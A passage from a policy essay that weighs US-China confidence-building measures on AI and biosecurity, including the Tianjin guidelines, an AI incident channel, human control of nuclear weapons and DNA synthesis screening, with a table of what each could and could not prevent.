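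The guidelines are hard to object to, which is both their strength and their weakness. They give a junior researcher something to point to when a supervisor proposes a reckless experiment, but they wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, whose scientists were obeying their government. They might not stop an ambitious individual either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Chinese ethics guidelines had opposed such work since 2003, but scientists had little reason to fear breaking them until the government attached penalties. A court sent He Jiankui to prison in 2019, and China strengthened its laws.

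In 2026 the United States tried to delete a mention of the guidelines from the BWC report, which is a little odd because Americans helped write them. The US government may object more to giving China credit than to the guidelines' contents. If so, American officials could support the same principles under another name.

### Whether these measures are only words

Most of these measures are only words at present. That doesn't settle whether they can work, since the hotline was also a short written agreement before it was built. A fairer test is what each measure could prevent and what people would see if it did.

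| Measure | What it could prevent | What it leaves untouched | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | A government mistaking an accident for an attack | Deliberate attacks, and accidents nobody notices | Staff answer test messages at any hour, and one side reports an accident before the other finds it |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | A launch ordered by a faulty program | False warnings and bad advice from AI | Each side explains which steps a person must take |
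| Human involvement in major military operations | A war that starts automatically | Automated weapons once fighting begins | Both governments publish the same definition |
| Exchange of testing methods | A developer missing a dangerous ability | The speed of the race, and state hacking | A developer delays or changes a model because of a shared test |
| DNA synthesis screening | Amateurs and small groups buying dangerous sequences | State programmes, and laboratories that make their own DNA | Suppliers in both countries stop most disguised orders, year after year |
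| Tianjin guidelines | Careless experiments by well-meaning scientists | Secret programmes and determined individuals | Institutions write binding rules and turn down experiments |

Screening is the only measure that already has a good test. Suppliers failed it badly in the one large trial, but having the test is still an advantage, because a government that wants to improve knows what to fix. The incident channel could have a test almost as good within weeks if the two governments named the people who would run the channel and began sending practice messages. Those messages would show only that the channel worked. No one can know whether either side would use it to admit a real accident until one happens.

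The nuclear pledge is harder to test because its success would look the same as if the pledge had never existed. The same is true of the human-involvement rule, which the Chinese government also has not publicly confirmed in the form Bessent described.

Weak measures can also do harm. A government may point to a dialogue as proof that it is dealing with AI risk and put off more demanding steps at home. Trump and Xi can both praise human control without slowing any training runs. Officials may also trust a channel too much and read silence from the other side as good news. These risks are reasons to describe the measures accurately, but poor reasons to refuse them, because the measures require little and neither government would currently accept many of the alternatives.

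Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the agencies that will run the incident channel and define what counts as an incident, even if they settle nothing about tariffs or chips.
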